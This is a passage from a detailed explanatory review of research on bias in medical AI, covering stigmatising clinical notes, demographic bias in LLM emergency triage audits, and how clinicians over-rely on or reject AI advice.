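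The second link may be weak, because reviewers in the San Francisco study of one-liners thought the model's wording was more neutral than the physicians'. For the fourth link, *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 66,297 sections of AI-drafted notes with the versions that clinicians signed. At least one word from a list of stigmatising terms appeared in 21.4% of the draft sections. Clinicians removed such a word from only 23% of those sections and added new ones elsewhere, so 24.0% of the signed sections contained one.

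This shows that clinicians leave most of a draft's wording in place and introduce such words themselves. But the software wrote these drafts from recordings of visits, not from old notes. The list also included "control", which made up a third of all matches in the drafts and is often harmless, as in "blood pressure control".

The loop could exist without AI. Mary Catherine Beach, who worked on the experiments with both trainees and models, described in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Words, Do No Harm* (2023) how each doctor treats a patient according to earlier doctors' impressions. A loop also doesn't have to increase bias. In the simulation by Adam and colleagues, the model reproduced only a third of the gap. If clinicians followed such a model exactly and a second model learned from their decisions in the same way, a gap of 30 points would shrink to about 10 and then to about 3. The gap would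 persist or grow if clinicians kept adding their own bias or a stronger model picked up more of the clues.

### Repairing the input

A hospital that cannot retrain a model can still change the text the model receives. Huang and colleagues took the most biased model for each condition and had it rewrite the stigmatising note in neutral language before choosing a treatment. This worked less well than letting the model reason for longer, which reduced the bias but did not remove it, especially at high doses. Neither method improved the attitude scores much. Rewriting "poorly compliant" as "has not taken hydroxyurea regularly" cannot restore a reason that the first doctor left out. A separate model might find the biased wording more reliably, and *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language* (2026) recommends training one to do this.

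Rewriting worked better on patients' own accounts. Singh and colleagues compared several methods on the 11 models that could carry them out:

| Method | Accuracy, clinician's voice | Accuracy, patients' voices | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 |
| Reason first, with an instruction to ignore the patient's voice | 66.3% | 58.7% | 7.7 |
| Rewrite as a clinical case, then answer | 63.3% | 58.6% | 4.7 |
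| Extract facts into a fixed form, then answer | 56.4% | 51.5% | 4.9 |

Rewriting halved the gap and made the answers to patients more accurate. Part of the gain came from also giving the model the exam's original question in this step. Extraction narrowed the gap just as much, but only because accuracy fell further for the clinician's voice than for the patients'. Extraction kept about 72% of the facts in the patients' accounts, while the rewrites kept 81% to 84%. The form had no field for home remedies or exposures, for example, so the model lost information that could matter to a diagnosis.

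The rewrites also added details that patients had not given. About a third added an age in years, which was typically wrong by eight years, and between 19% and 29% added a vital sign, test result or dose. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians keep the patient's original words in view.

In the Boston and New York study, models could still identify patients' race after researchers deleted words such as "Black" and "white" from the notes. When the researchers also deleted the 25 words most predictive of each race from the Boston notes, the best model still ranked the patients correctly 73% of the time. Those words included "sickle", "asthma" and "pale", so a hospital that deleted them to hide a patient's race would also delete symptoms and diagnoses.

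## Bias in triage suggestions

Emergency staff already give some groups of patients less urgent triage levels than others. A model that advises them could copy these differences, reduce them or add new ones. Researchers have run several audits to find out which happens, but the results conflict.

### Human triage

Nurses set triage levels quickly and with little information, and are often wrong. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* cites a study of more than five million American emergency visits in which staff gave the wrong level to about a third of the most serious cases. They were 41% more likely to under-triage a Black man than a white woman. *EQUITRIAGE* cites a comparison of matched cases in which Black patients got less urgent levels and waited longer than white patients.

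Women also wait longer than men for an evaluation when they have acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart. Young and Matthews describe a study of emergency patients with similar pain scores in which 60% of the women and 67% of the men got a painkiller, and the women waited longer for it.

These studies compare different people, so part of each gap may come from signs of illness that weren't recorded. The audits below avoid this problem with counterfactual tests, but they tested only models, so they can't show whether a model is more or less biased than the nurse it would advise.

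### How accurately models triage

Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, tested models on three sets of cases: teaching cases from the ESI handbook, 580 patients from a Korean hospital and 1,000 from Boston. The table shows how often GPT-4o was wrong when the researchers simply asked it for a level:

| Cases | Who set the correct level | Over-triage | Under-triage |
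|---|---|---|---|
| ESI handbook | Handbook authors | 4.5% | 16.9% |
| Korean hospital | Experts, afterwards | 35.2% | 12.8% |
| Boston hospital | The triage nurse | 11.4% | 31.8% |

GPT-4o appears too cautious compared with the Korean experts and not cautious enough compared with the Boston nurses. The Korean hospital uses a different five-level scale, which may explain some of this discrepancy. The Boston nurses also made mistakes, so the model may have been right in some of the cases counted as under-triage there.

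Results improved when the prompt included the 40 past Boston patients most similar to the new one, with the triage levels nurses had given them. Under-triage fell to 14.3%, though over-triage rose to 18.4%. Reasoning did not help, with under-triage at 35.7% when GPT-4o followed detailed step-by-step guidelines and 43.4% for o3-mini, a reasoning model. But adding examples also brings nurses' past decisions into the prompt, including any unfair ones, and Lee and colleagues ran their bias tests without examples.

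Models also seldom use the most urgent level. *EQUITRIAGE* deliberately included many severe cases, and nurses had put 16.8% of its patients at level 1. Gemini 3 Flash put 1.6% there, and rated 78% of the nurses' level 1 patients as level 2. Patients who consult a chatbot at home face a similar risk. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health service, which under-triaged 52% of emergencies, according to iatroX's *ChatGPT Health Under-Triaged 52% of Emergencies*.

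### Swapping the patient's sex

*EQUITRIAGE*, by the researchers who later ran the pain-management audit, is the largest test of sex bias in triage by general-purpose models. It used 9,346 cases built from Boston emergency records, each combining a real patient's complaint, vital signs and medicines with an invented first name. A second version of each case switched the patient's sex and used a new name typical of the same race. The study asked five models for an ESI level for each version.

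They also ran both versions with the name, age and sex removed, which they call blinding. In the table, the ratio is the number of pairs in which the woman got the less urgent level divided by the number in which the man did. The net shift is the difference between those two numbers as a share of all pairs, and it can be calculated from the flip rate and the ratio.

| Model | Flip rate | Ratio, women to men | Net shift | Flip rate when blinded |
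|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 4.4 points against women | 11.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 1.7 points against women | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 0.5 points against women | 4.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 0.5 points against men | 13.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 1.8 points against men | 63.5% |

*EQUITRIAGE* concludes that all five models react to gender by more than random variation, but the blinded results cast doubt on this for DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron. Blinding removes everything that differs between the two versions of a case, so the model rates the same text twice and any flips are noise. These three models' ratings flipped about as often on identical text as on text that differed by sex, or more often. The comparison is rough because removing the patient's age may make a case harder to rate. But the researchers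 measured random variation directly only for Gemini (2 changes in 499 reruns), so Nemotron's 43.8% flip rate may be mostly instability.

The direction of the flips is better evidence, because noise alone would split them about evenly. In every 1,000 pairs, DeepSeek gave the less urgent level to about 82 women and 38 men. Gemini's smaller skew against women and Nemotron's against men were also statistically significant, but the other two models' skews were not. DeepSeek reacted mainly to the stated sex. When the researchers changed only the words for the patient's sex and kept the name, the ratio between the two directions was still 1.57, compared with 1.02 when they changed only the name, to another of the same sex and race.

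*EQUITRIAGE* describes these biases as much larger than the one the Bordeaux researchers found, but it compares its ratios with their percentage. The net shifts are a fairer comparison, and the Bordeaux figure it cites, about 2.1%, is between those for Gemini and DeepSeek.

The skew was strongest for chest pain. DeepSeek gave the less urgent level to the woman in 91 pairs and to the man in 10, and Gemini's ratio was 4.8 to 1. This resembles the human record on heart disease, but the pattern by age does not. Women under 50 in hospital with a heart attack have died at more than twice the rate of men their age, and the gap shrinks with age. Gemini's ratio instead rose with age, from 0.91 for patients under 45 to 2.13 for those aged 65 and over.

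### Changing the prompt

The researchers tried three ways to reduce the bias without retraining the models. One, telling the models to ignore demographics, lowered Gemini's ratio from 1.34 to 1.10 but barely changed DeepSeek's. It also made two models much less consistent. Mistral's flip rate rose from 12.7% to 34.3%, and GPT-4.1 Nano's rose from 9.9% to 38.1%.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced all five models' agreement with the nurses. With this prompt, Gemini put 93% of patients at level 1, which treats men and women equally but is useless for deciding which patients to treat first.

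Blinding brought DeepSeek's ratio to 1.00, which was almost guaranteed because the two versions had become the same text. This does not show that blinding would remove bias in practice, since a real woman's record may contain other clues to her sex, and those clues were identical in both versions here. Blinding also lowered agreement with the nurses, on a scale where 1 is perfect, from 0.535 to 0.446 for DeepSeek and from 0.598 to 0.584 for Gemini. Some of that drop probably came from removing age, which nurses have good reason to consider.

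### Likely diagnoses and dangerous ones

Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, found a much larger sex difference in three newer models. The invented patient had a persistent headache, blurred vision, visual disturbances and nausea in the mornings. Wong varied only the patient's age and sex and ran each version 30 times per model. The table shows how often the models sent younger patients to an emergency room:

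| Model | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 23.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.7% | 66.7% |

At age 65, the difference disappeared in all three models.

The models' diagnoses may explain the difference. For young women, they tended to diagnose idiopathic intracranial hypertension, which is raised pressure around the brain without a tumour or other clear cause, and recommended a doctor's appointment. For men, they diagnosed raised pressure in general and listed a tumour or other growth as a possible cause. Yet they rated the symptoms as similarly severe in both sexes, at 7 to 9 out of 10.

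Idiopathic intracranial hypertension is more common in women of childbearing age, which partly justifies the difference in diagnosis, but the difference in urgency is harder to defend. A triage nurse has to ask whether the situation is high-risk, and a less likely but dangerous cause can make it so. A young woman's higher chance of one condition doesn't rule out a tumour. Wong concludes that triage software should judge urgency separately from the most probable diagnosis.

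The study covers one set of symptoms. Thirty runs per version show fairly clearly how the models handle this patient, but not how often the same thing happens with other complaints.

### Race and sex together

A test that varies only sex can miss a bias that affects, say, Black women but not white women. Lee and colleagues therefore gave each of about 190 Boston patients 12 identities, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial groups. Seven models rated every version. The table shows the groups with the most and least urgent average levels, where a lower number is more urgent:

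| Model | Most urgent | Least urgent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Native Hawaiian women (2.38) | White men (3.05) | 0.66 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Native Hawaiian women (2.17) | American Indian men (2.80) | 0.63 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Black women (2.52) | White men, Asian men (3.10) | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | Hispanic men (2.89) | American Indian men and women (3.18) | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Hispanic men (2.81) | Black men (2.90) | 0.08 |
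| o3-mini | Native Hawaiian women (2.84) | Native Hawaiian men (2.91) | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | American Indian men, Native Hawaiian men (2.46) | White men (2.52) | 0.06 |

With 12 groups, some gap between the highest and lowest would appear by chance. The differences for Gemini and o3-mini were not statistically significant. But GPT-4o mini's gap of two-thirds of a level is large enough to matter to a patient.

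Three models rated women as significantly more urgent than men, the opposite of DeepSeek's skew. Lee and colleagues write that all the models gave white men the lowest priority, but in their results this is true of only three of the seven, including a tie. Several models did, however, favour groups that human triage has often disadvantaged. Lee and colleagues suggest that safety training may have caused this by overcorrecting, though they could not test it.

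Step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap in GPT-4o mini's suggested triage levels between white men and Native Hawaiian women to less than a quarter of a level. In GPT-4o, however, the combined effect of sex and race became statistically significant only when the model reasoned step by step. *EQUITRIAGE* found that reasoning prompts made four of its five models less consistent, so a hospital can't assume that these prompts make triage fairer.

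### Income, housing and other social details

*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, by Omar, Soffer and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, April 2025), used the widest range of patient labels. It is separate from the review that reported bias in 22 of 24 papers. The researchers took 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half invented, and paired each with 32 patient profiles. Nine models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations about triage, tests and treatment.

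The models sometimes changed the triage priority, tests or treatment when only the patient's profile differed, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making*. They recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times as often as the cases warranted. They also recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients than for low-income ones.

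An unnecessary mental health referral can harm an emergency patient if it draws attention away from a physical illness. The result for scans is harder to interpret because more scans are not always better care, but a patient's income is not a medical reason to order one. The number of outputs also makes the evidence look broader than it is, because they all concern the same 1,000 cases, with about six recommendations from each model for each version of a case. With so many outputs, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant.

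*Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* tested details that don't name a group. It took 220 records from the Boston hospital's public sample and added one sentence at a time to each, about one of 32 features of the patient's life. Each feature had two versions; for example, a patient either had "comprehensive private insurance coverage" or was uninsured and had put off care because of the cost. GPT-4o mini rated each case without an added sentence and with each one.

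The average level differed significantly between the two versions for about three-quarters of the features. Some features moved the rating in the same direction in both versions, as if the model had reacted to the topic rather than to what the sentence said about it.

In the study, GPT-4o mini rated patients who came by ambulance as more urgent. Among patients at the same triage level in the Boston records, white patients were more likely than Black patients to arrive by ambulance. A model that treats ambulance arrival as a sign of urgency would therefore tend to rate white patients as more urgent, even if it never processed any text about race.

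Not every shift of this kind is a bias. Ambulance crews bring many of the sickest patients. Other test sentences described a hospital discharge within the past two weeks or a patient's fear of a violent partner, and a nurse could reasonably treat either as a sign of risk. The finding that three-quarters of the features mattered therefore covers both unfair and sensible shifts. It also comes from one small model, which had the widest gaps between groups in Lee and colleagues' test.

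### Judging against what happened to the patient

When a model gives a man triage level 2 and an otherwise identical woman level 3, the test shows that the model is inconsistent, but not which level is right. Comparing the model's suggestion with the nurse's decision doesn't settle this if the nurse may also have been biased. Researchers can learn more by checking what later happened to the patient.

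For each triage level a model assigned, *EQUITRIAGE* compared the shares of women and men who were admitted, transferred or died. DeepSeek had the strongest skew against women, but its figures for the two sexes never differed by more than 1.3 percentage points. A net shift that affects about 4 in 100 patients is too small to change a group's admission rate much, so a hospital that checked only these averages would have missed the skew.

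Jarrett and colleagues used outcomes more directly in a 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine*. They used real emergency department records from Stanford and Boston to pair patients who seemed equally ill on arrival. Only one patient in each pair later deteriorated. Three open-source models had to choose which patient should have priority. With only neutral clinical information, all three gave priority well over half the time to the patient who later deteriorated, according to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026).

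The researchers then added one detail to the record of the patient who later deteriorated. Suppose a model correctly puts a woman ahead of a man, and she goes to intensive care that night. If the model puts the man first once her record mentions "17 visits in the past 12 months", the new order is wrong as well as inconsistent.

Jarrett and colleagues tested 18 kinds of patient detail in 221,556 comparisons. Alexander (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* that a label for frequent visitors caused harmful changes in every model and at both hospitals, in up to 9.4% of comparisons. A history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Young and Matthews report that details about homelessness, substance use and age also caused harmful changes. Race, language and insurance status had no consistent harmful effect.

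Those null results strengthen the other findings. Adding any sentence to a record might change some answers at random, and a count of harmful changes would include any of these that were harmful. But a sentence about insurance alters the record about as much as one about psychiatric history, so editing alone is unlikely to explain why only some details did consistent harm.

Stigmatising versions of a detail caused harmful changes more often than neutral versions did, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. This fits the experiments on stigmatising notes, but the paired phrases again differ in more than tone. One pair contrasts "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". These phrases describe different medical facts, since the second patient has used heroin that day.

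The researchers also could not use this design to tell prejudice from a useful clue, because they attached each detail to a patient they already knew would deteriorate. Any detail that lowered the model's estimate of risk would therefore count as harmful. Suppose frequent visitors deteriorate less often than other patients who look equally ill. A model that gave them lower priority would be right more often than wrong across a whole department, but would still fail this test. To tell the difference, researchers would also need to know how often real patients with each detail deteriorated.

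Outcomes can also be biased. Of two equally ill patients, one may deteriorate because staff made them wait, while prompt treatment may save the other. Choosing between two patients is also simpler than managing a full waiting room. Still, this audit comes closer than the others to measuring harm, because a model can't do well merely by agreeing with biased nurses.

### Why the results disagree

One explanation is that newer models are less biased. Young and Matthews argue this for pain, where GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated patients differently by race and sex but recent models mostly did not. The triage evidence fits less well, because Wong's models were newer than any in Lee and colleagues' study yet showed the widest gap. Models released within about a year of each other, such as Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, also differed greatly. A model's age therefore poorly predicts how it will treat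 a particular patient.

The choice of cases explains more of the difference in results. An invented case can be so evenly balanced between two answers that a slight influence changes the result almost every time. Wong's patient seems to be such a case, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended an emergency room for nearly all the young men and almost none of the young women. Most real cases are clearer, and in a sample of thousands they lower the average, so a gap of 90 percentage points for one set of symptoms is compatible with an average gap of 2 or 4 points. The average matters for comparing products, but it can hide a serious problem with a single complaint, such as chest pain.

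Researchers also use "bias" to mean different measurements. Nemotron's flip rate was more than three times DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek had the largest net shift against women in the study. Ranking the two models by flip rate alone would put them in the wrong order for anyone worried about women's care. Some of the variation may come from outside the model. In a follow-up test of Gemini, three edits each changed 18% to 19% of triage levels, more than the 11.7% from changing name and sex together. The researchers ran the follow-up through a different provider, which may account for much of the increase.

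Explicit labels may matter most for the results on race. In the pain audit, 15 of 17 configurations rated Black patients' pain slightly higher than white patients' when the prompt stated race, and the effect was weaker when only a name suggested race. Young and Matthews think training may have taught models to respond carefully to such labels, though they did not test this. If so, an audit using records that include the word "Black" may miss how a model treats a patient whose race is apparent only from other details.

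This could also explain the split in the outcome-based audit. Developers have had an obvious reason to train models not to react to race, and less reason to train them not to react to "frequent visitor" or "homeless". But if homelessness is more common among a hospital's Black patients than its white patients, a model that moves homeless patients down the queue will delay a larger share of Black patients, even if the word "Black" has no effect on its suggestions.

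## How clinicians respond when the model is wrong

The harm from a biased suggestion or summary depends on how clinicians respond to it. They can over-rely on a model by accepting wrong advice (automation bias) or under-rely on it by rejecting correct advice. Experiments have found both, sometimes in the same group of doctors. Most of these experiments tested ordinary medical errors, but one trial, described in the next section, also varied the patient's race and sex.

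### Why wrong advice gets through

A doctor may need longer to check a model's summary than to write her own. If the summary contains 30 statements and she needs 40 seconds to find each one in the record, checking them all takes 20 minutes. She will probably check a few statements or none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites research in which people deferred to an algorithm more when its output was harder to verify.

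AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a study in which a model's systematically biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. Adding explanations raised it to only 63.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. In an accompanying editorial, Rohan Khera and colleagues argued that time pressure would make such errors worse in practice. This is plausible, since a busy doctor has less chance to check, but the main trials of language models don't test it because they gave doctors at least 10 minutes per case and no queue of patients.

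Clinicians may also become less careful when a model is reliable. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality warns that people monitor automated systems poorly, especially systems that seldom fail. If a model is wrong once in 200 cases, a doctor may check a hundred correct suggestions, stop checking and then miss the error. A better model makes fewer errors, but clinicians may catch a smaller share of them.

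Fluent writing can make a wrong answer more convincing, at least to people without medical training. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 members of the public whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without the answer of an image-recognition model, which was right about ten and wrong about two. The model's answer came with one of four kinds of explanation, and the table shows how each changed accuracy, in percentage points:

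| What people saw | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map of the relevant areas | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanations helped most when the image model's answer was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. They often presented ambiguous features, such as a slightly uneven border, as support for whichever answer the model had given, but they rarely contained invented signs of disease.

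It is less clear that fluent text misleads clinicians in the same way. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls the idea plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

Qazi and colleagues tested doctors' reliance on a chatbot in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 participants had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients.

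For each case, the physicians could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o or rely on conventional resources. Half received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received a set in which the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six. Three physicians then scored the answers without knowing who had received which version. They assessed the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

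| Outcome | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Raw gap | Adjusted gap (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The raw gap is the difference between the two groups' average scores. An adjusted gap estimates what that difference would have been if the groups had been alike in other respects, such as the doctors' ability and the difficulty of the cases they finished. In a hypothetical trial, doctors given correct advice score 90% on easy cases and 70% on hard ones, and errors in the advice lower both scores by 14 points. The first group answers equal numbers of easy and hard cases and averages 80%. Some of the second group run out of time before the hard cases, so 62% of that group's answers are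 to easy ones and it averages 68.4%. The raw gap is then 11.6 points, smaller than the 14-point effect of the errors. Adjustment can also shrink a gap. In an earlier trial of GPT-4 by another team, it reduced the difference from 7.3 points to 6.5.

The averages probably understate how much a wrong recommendation affects someone who reads it. Three of the six cases contained no error, so if the whole loss came from the other three, it was about 28 points per case. Also, only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

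But no group worked without ChatGPT, so the gap combines two effects. The physicians given altered recommendations did not get the help that correct advice gave the others, and some may also have abandoned a diagnosis they would have got right on their own. Only the second effect leaves patients worse off than if the hospital had no AI. A separate simulation with 223 healthcare professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, found that wrong advice reduced their accuracy below what they achieved without AI.

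The trial was small, but its reliance on six invented cases and on errors the researchers chose is a more serious limit. The researchers had planned for 25 doctors per group, enough to detect a difference of 8 points, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?*, and they found a much larger difference. They designed the errors to be subtle and clinically significant but still identifiable by a trained doctor, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*.

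Errors caused by training-data bias may be hard for clinicians to catch, because a model that learned from doctors' notes can repeat mistakes that doctors tend to make. For example, a physician who already doubts a patient's pain has little reason to question a summary that understates it.

### Whether experience protects

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years' experience. Each looked at 12 photographs of skin conditions and entered up to three diagnoses, with and without suggestions from an image model that was right about 79% of the time. Correct suggestions greatly improved the physicians' accuracy, while wrong ones barely changed it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes clinical expertise as a "firewall" against bad advice.

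The physicians' scores allow a less flattering explanation of why they resisted wrong advice. Without AI, their first choice was correct only 11.5% of the time. Wrong advice could do little to lower that accuracy, since a doctor who doesn't recognise a rash has no correct diagnosis to abandon. With AI, their first choice was correct only about a third of the time, although the model had suggested the right diagnosis in nearly four out of five cases. They may have resisted bad advice partly because they gave limited weight to any advice. Many did include the correct condition among their top three diagnoses, and accuracy by that measure rose from 16.1% without AI to about 60% with it.

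The researchers also gave the task to 320 medical students, who relied on the model more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. This supports the idea that expertise protects against over-reliance. But the study counted participants as deferential if they were correct only in cases where the model was also correct. A doctor who ignores the model but can't diagnose the difficult cases also fits that definition. The definition may therefore partly explain why deferential physicians had lower scores before they saw any advice.

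Experienced doctors did much worse in an earlier mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
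|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These readers were good at the task, so they had much more accuracy to lose than the physicians in the skin study. More experienced readers lost less accuracy, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The result may not apply fully to language models, because the suggestion was a category with no argument that a radiologist could check for flaws.

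### Judging before seeing the answer

People who see a number or an opinion before judging for themselves tend to stay close to it, an effect called anchoring. One obvious safeguard is to have clinicians record their own view before seeing the model's output.

In the skin study, half the participants did this. The others saw the model's suggestion from the start, then reconsidered their answers with it hidden. Seeing the suggestion first increased the share of physicians who were deferential. The increase was largest, at 19 percentage points, when the suggestion came with a language model's explanation. But the 153 physicians were divided among eight versions of the task, with about 19 in each, so that increase amounts to roughly four people. The order did not significantly affect the physicians' final accuracy. Because the model was right far more often than they were, deferring to it did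 little harm on average.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues varied whether 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, saw a language model's analysis before or after giving their own. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case independently, compare its conclusions with the physician's and comment on the differences. One group saw the model's analysis first. The other answered first with conventional resources, then saw the analysis and could revise their answers.

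Physicians scored 85% when the AI gave its assessment before they gave theirs and 82% when it came after, a difference that chance could explain. They scored 75% with conventional resources alone. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI's assessment first scored 8.9 points higher.

This doesn't make it safer to show the AI's answer first, because the trial included no planted errors and the model alone scored 87%, so a physician who copied it would usually have gained. An order that encourages deference can raise scores in a trial of a strong model but could lower them in cases where that model fails. Even here, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 and rose in 52 of the 146 cases in which physicians revised their own answers after seeing the AI's.

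Physicians who judged first also took about a minute longer per case, but the difference was not statistically significant. When Everett and colleagues excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became significant.

Less expectedly, the model also anchored on the physicians' answers. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the instructions told the model to disregard those answers. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the model's supposedly independent list 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, and 3% of the time when the AI had. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore keep the clinician's answer out of the prompt until the model has given its own.

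### When outcomes contradict the algorithm

Doctors might still correct a bad tool over time by observing what happens to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with practising physicians. An AI system labelled invented patients as either highly or barely sensitive to a medicine. The labels were worthless because all the patients responded the same way. For each patient, the physicians decided whether to give the medicine and then learned the outcome.

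Vinas and colleagues report that physicians kept trusting the labels in both experiments, despite the feedback. In the first experiment, the medicine worked moderately well for both groups. In the second, it did not work at all, and the physicians failed to notice.

DHInsights attributes this behaviour to professional laziness, but the evidence the physicians needed is easy to misread. Suppose 60% of patients recover with or without a medicine, and a doctor gives it to 40 of 50 "sensitive" patients and 10 of 50 "insensitive" ones. She sees 24 treated patients recover in the first group and only 6 in the second, which seems to confirm the labels. To find the error, she would have to compare recovery rates (24 of 40 and 6 of 10 are both 60%) and then check them against the rates among patients she did not treat.

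DHInsights reports that the effect may be weaker in real practice, particularly in specialties where doctors constantly adjust treatment. It could also be stronger, because the feedback in the experiments was immediate, whereas a triage nurse who accepts a level that is too low may never learn what happened to the patient.

### When clinicians reject good advice

In the first well-known trial of a chatbot for diagnosis, physicians appeared to rely on it too little. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 25 American physicians access to GPT-4 in late 2023 and had another 25 use only conventional resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

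The physicians therefore had access to better answers than they gave. They may have rejected good advice, but they may also have received worse advice, since the researchers had refined the prompt for testing GPT-4 alone and the physicians had no training in writing prompts. The trial by Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring, and its physicians did benefit. They pasted in the whole case, and the system set out points of disagreement. Everett and colleagues credit this design for the benefit, because their model alone did no better than the one in the earlier trial. Their participants had also used AI more before the trial, which may explain part of the gain.

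Goh and colleagues found that GPT-4 helped physicians in a second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025). The trial covered decisions about tests and treatment that often have no single right answer, such as whether to biopsy a lump in the lung immediately or later. The 92 physicians scored 43.0% with GPT-4 and 35.7% without it, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, so in this trial physicians using the model did about as well as the model alone.

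Some of that gain came from longer answers, which tended to score higher. Adjusting for length reduced the difference to 3.7 points. The graders also didn't deduct points for bad answers, so harmful advice could have gone unnoticed in the main result. A separate check found potential for severe harm in 7.7% of answers with GPT-4 and 7.5% without it. Physicians using GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case. Both trials are outdated as product tests because OpenAI has since released much stronger models, but clinicians lose more by ignoring good advice when the model is stronger.

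Algorithm aversion is the rejection of an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. It appears in about 75% of studies and is strongest among highly trained experts, according to Medical Economics. The article also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which physicians working with AI did no better than AI alone. Telling doctors to trust the model less could therefore harm some patients while protecting others.

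### Editing an AI draft

A doctor who receives a draft summary has to find its errors without being told that a decision is at stake. Researchers at NYU Langone Health studied this in 100 general medicine admissions, using a tool in Epic's record system that drafts an account of a patient's hospital stay. Residents (doctors in specialist training) edited a smaller share of the AI's drafts than of drafts written by physicians. Senior (attending) physicians then reviewed the notes and found more inaccuracies in those that had started as AI drafts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*. They also rated the AI-drafted notes as more complete and about equally concise and cohesive.

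William Small, who led the study, thinks that polished text convinces readers it is correct. Residents edited the AI drafts less and left more errors in them, which fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because the AI drafts may have started with more errors. If AI drafts start with 20 errors and physicians' drafts with 8, residents who correct half of each will leave 10 and 4, even though they were equally alert to both. To measure over-reliance, researchers would need to count the errors before and after editing and compare the share that residents caught in each type of draft.

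*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients, in which researchers checked whether physicians were adopting the chatbot's assessments. A classifier could hardly tell whether a note came from a consultation that used the chatbot. Notes from consultations with and without it also did not differ significantly in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. These results suggest that physicians did little copying, but they do not show what physicians do when an assessment is wrong. Copying may also be more likely with a draft like NYU Langone's, because errors stay in the note unless someone removes them.

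### Links to the source

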